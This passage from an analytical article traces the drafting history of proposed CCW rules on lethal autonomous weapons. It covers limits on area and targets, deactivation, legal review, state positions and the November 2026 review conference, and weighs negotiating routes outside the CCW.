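The limits on area have a clearer history. Lin and colleagues suggested confining early robots to a kill box, and the December draft would "limit the operation of LAWS [lethal autonomous weapon systems] to a defined perimeter". The draft omits the presumption that made a kill box dangerous, that everyone inside is a target, and it separately forbids attacks on civilians. Its only connection with the Cal Poly report is a resemblance, but it shares wording with the Red Cross's 2021 position, which named limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale.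 The expert group's 2023 report took up the same four limits, and the December draft repeats them and adds one on the number of engagements.

Like the Pentagon's directive, the draft sets no maximum area or duration. It also says only that states "should" adopt its measures, whereas American forces must follow the directive.

The idea of attacking only machines came close to adoption but failed. John Canning had proposed it to the American military in 2006. The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the Red Cross understood as military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. By July the restriction had been removed, and the Red Cross asked for it to be restored, along with a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording of that ban comes from the definition of an anti-personnel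 mine in the 1997 treaty banning them, and this origin is much better documented than a link to Canning.

The two proposals also differ on whether a robot may shoot at the rifle in a man's hands. Canning's would allow this. The Red Cross's ban extends to any target profile that "otherwise represents" a person, and since a moving rifle usually does, the ban would usually cover it.

The restriction to military objectives by nature would prevent armies from using autonomous weapons against many targets. A lorry carrying ammunition or a house with a mortar behind it is a target only because of how the enemy is using it, so an autonomous weapon could not attack either. The separate ban on targeting people would limit armies less at present, but the September text omits that too. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* described the ban as critical but unlikely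 to be adopted soon.

Deactivation fared better and is not among the late cuts that Human Rights Watch listed. Under the December draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The 1996 rules on mines define all three self-acting mechanisms, and the American paper of 2018 cited them as an existing humanitarian benefit. Lin and colleagues had also discussed kill switches, but the mine rules and the American paper were closer models for the drafters.

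Almost everyone wanted legal review, and the drafters took the requirement from the 1977 protocol, following its wording closely. The December draft also calls for another review when a modification significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The Pentagon's directive has a similar rule. The December draft listed reviews among the things states "should" do, but by September, according to the Turkish delegate, the paragraph on reviews used "must". Turkey, which has not joined the 1977 protocol, accepted this wording on the understanding that each state would follow only its own existing obligations.

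The December draft does not include Arkin's software conscience. It states that the laws of war impose duties on states and individuals, "not on machines", and says that a human should assess the legal obligations in an attack. An army could still install the software as an extra check, but it could not treat the software's approval as the legal assessment. Delegates heard Arkin's proposal and the drafters took the opposite approach, but we cannot show that Sharkey's reply persuaded them. Most military lawyers would have wanted a person to answer for an attack anyway.

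The talks never came close to adopting the moratorium that Heyns had requested. The closest provision in the December draft is a request that states not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with an exception for a few kept for training and countermeasures. Any state that believes its own weapon is lawful can continue these activities. A stronger clause was nearly impossible because the talks required consensus, so any state that would have had to pause could block it. By November 2026, campaigners were telling reporters that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflicts.

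### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued against new rules at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate said that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody had offered convincing reasons for further restrictions, and that such weapons could also reduce harm. He accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

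The United States has reached a similar position. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support, according to Human Rights Watch. Its delegation said then that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour. Turkey, an exporter of armed drones, went further in September and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

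Nobody in the talks disputes that the laws of war apply, but participants disagree about what follows from that. Those laws forbid certain results, such as an indiscriminate attack, and require feasible precautions, but they do not specify what a commander must know about a place, how recently someone must have looked at it, or whether anyone must be able to call the weapon back. Suppose one army lets a munition hunt for lorry-mounted launchers across 20 square kilometres for an hour, while another thinks nobody could justify more than ten minutes. Both can cite the duty of precaution, and under Russia's approach each is entitled to decide for itself.

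Austria gave that as its reason for wanting a protocol. Its delegate warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2021 that disagreement over what the law requires is itself a reason to clarify it.

Defenders of existing law fairly argue that a time limit that looks cautious for today's munitions could be absurd for those of 2040, and that general rules cover weapons no drafter foresaw. But the CCW's parties have added specific rules to general ones before. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 and set failure rates for scattered mines in 1996, although general duties already covered both. A protocol could also specify who must decide and what that person must know, and leave the length of any time limit to national orders.

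The Red Cross thinks existing law already demands a great deal of commanders, but some armies don't accept that reading. This is one reason it also wants new law. The other is a gap in existing law, which has no rule banning all autonomous weapons that target people.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and supporters of a treaty had aimed for this one. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the draft. A year later there were 76, including 70 CCW parties.

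Shortly before the conference, the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members can vote on disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the resolution passed on 29 October by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. When the full Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it, so the United States and Israel have since hardened their position.

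Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) set out campaigners' call for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which credits Reuters, reports that about 100 countries backed binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

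The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The wording has changed slowly since the talks began. The 2023 entry below is from a UN (2025) document.

| Year | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area |
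| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature |
| 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should bind |

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because it requires the experts to produce an instrument rather than a list of what one might contain. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they can also recommend that it become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*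 (2026).

It is uncertain how much the missing verb matters. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions without specifying that it would be legally binding, and within a year they had adopted a binding protocol. They later negotiated on cluster munitions for several years, but finished in 2011 without an agreement. The outcome depended each time on whether the large military powers wanted one. At least three of those powers currently do not want a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and if the experts keep meeting for ten days a year, they will have only 20 days to change those powers' minds.

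A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia or the United States could allow one to be adopted without joining it. But they have reason to block one, because a protocol adopted by consensus would set a standard that allies, courts and suppliers might apply to them anyway. Supporters want a protocol for the same reason.

### Talks outside the CCW

Since at least 2021, supporters of a treaty have considered other routes that no single state could block. A group of willing states could negotiate on their own, as others did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also vote to open negotiations, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

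The UN General Assembly held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, and 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). But the Assembly's resolution 80/57, later that year, left the work in Geneva by telling the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". In Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), campaigners alleged that some states had agreed to a long CCW mandate to keep the Assembly from acting. That motive is hard to prove, though Russia has said openly that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. The new CCW mandate could also keep the Assembly from acting until 2028.

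The CCW also has a little-used procedure, under Article 8, that lets a majority of the parties require a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65 parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 in support of negotiations in August, and 70 supported them in September. But the conference would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, as states did with the convention itself, so it could end without one.

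Support for leaving the CCW is weaker than the 163 votes in October suggest. At least 35 of those states are not parties to it, so they would lose nothing by moving, but many of the others have said they prefer to keep the work in Geneva. Britain, for example, calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work because it brings in legal, military and technical experts. A state can also vote for a resolution that asks for negotiations and then stay away from a conference that the United States is boycotting.

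An outside treaty would probably be stricter. It could restore the ban on targeting people and the clauses on predictability, and cover police as well as soldiers. But it would begin without most of the states that oppose binding rules, including some of the leading developers. The mine treaty had the same weakness and still worked better than sceptics expected. The United States never joined but largely stopped using anti-personnel mines, and most producers stopped making them. Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise, because the same drone may be lawful or banned depending on its software, which outsiders can't see.

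Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they wanted mines for their own defence. Their withdrawal is also a warning for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because governments in that position are unlikely to give up weapons that Russia keeps. They would give up much less under a narrow treaty that banned only weapons that select people as targets and let them keep their air defences and tank-hunting munitions.
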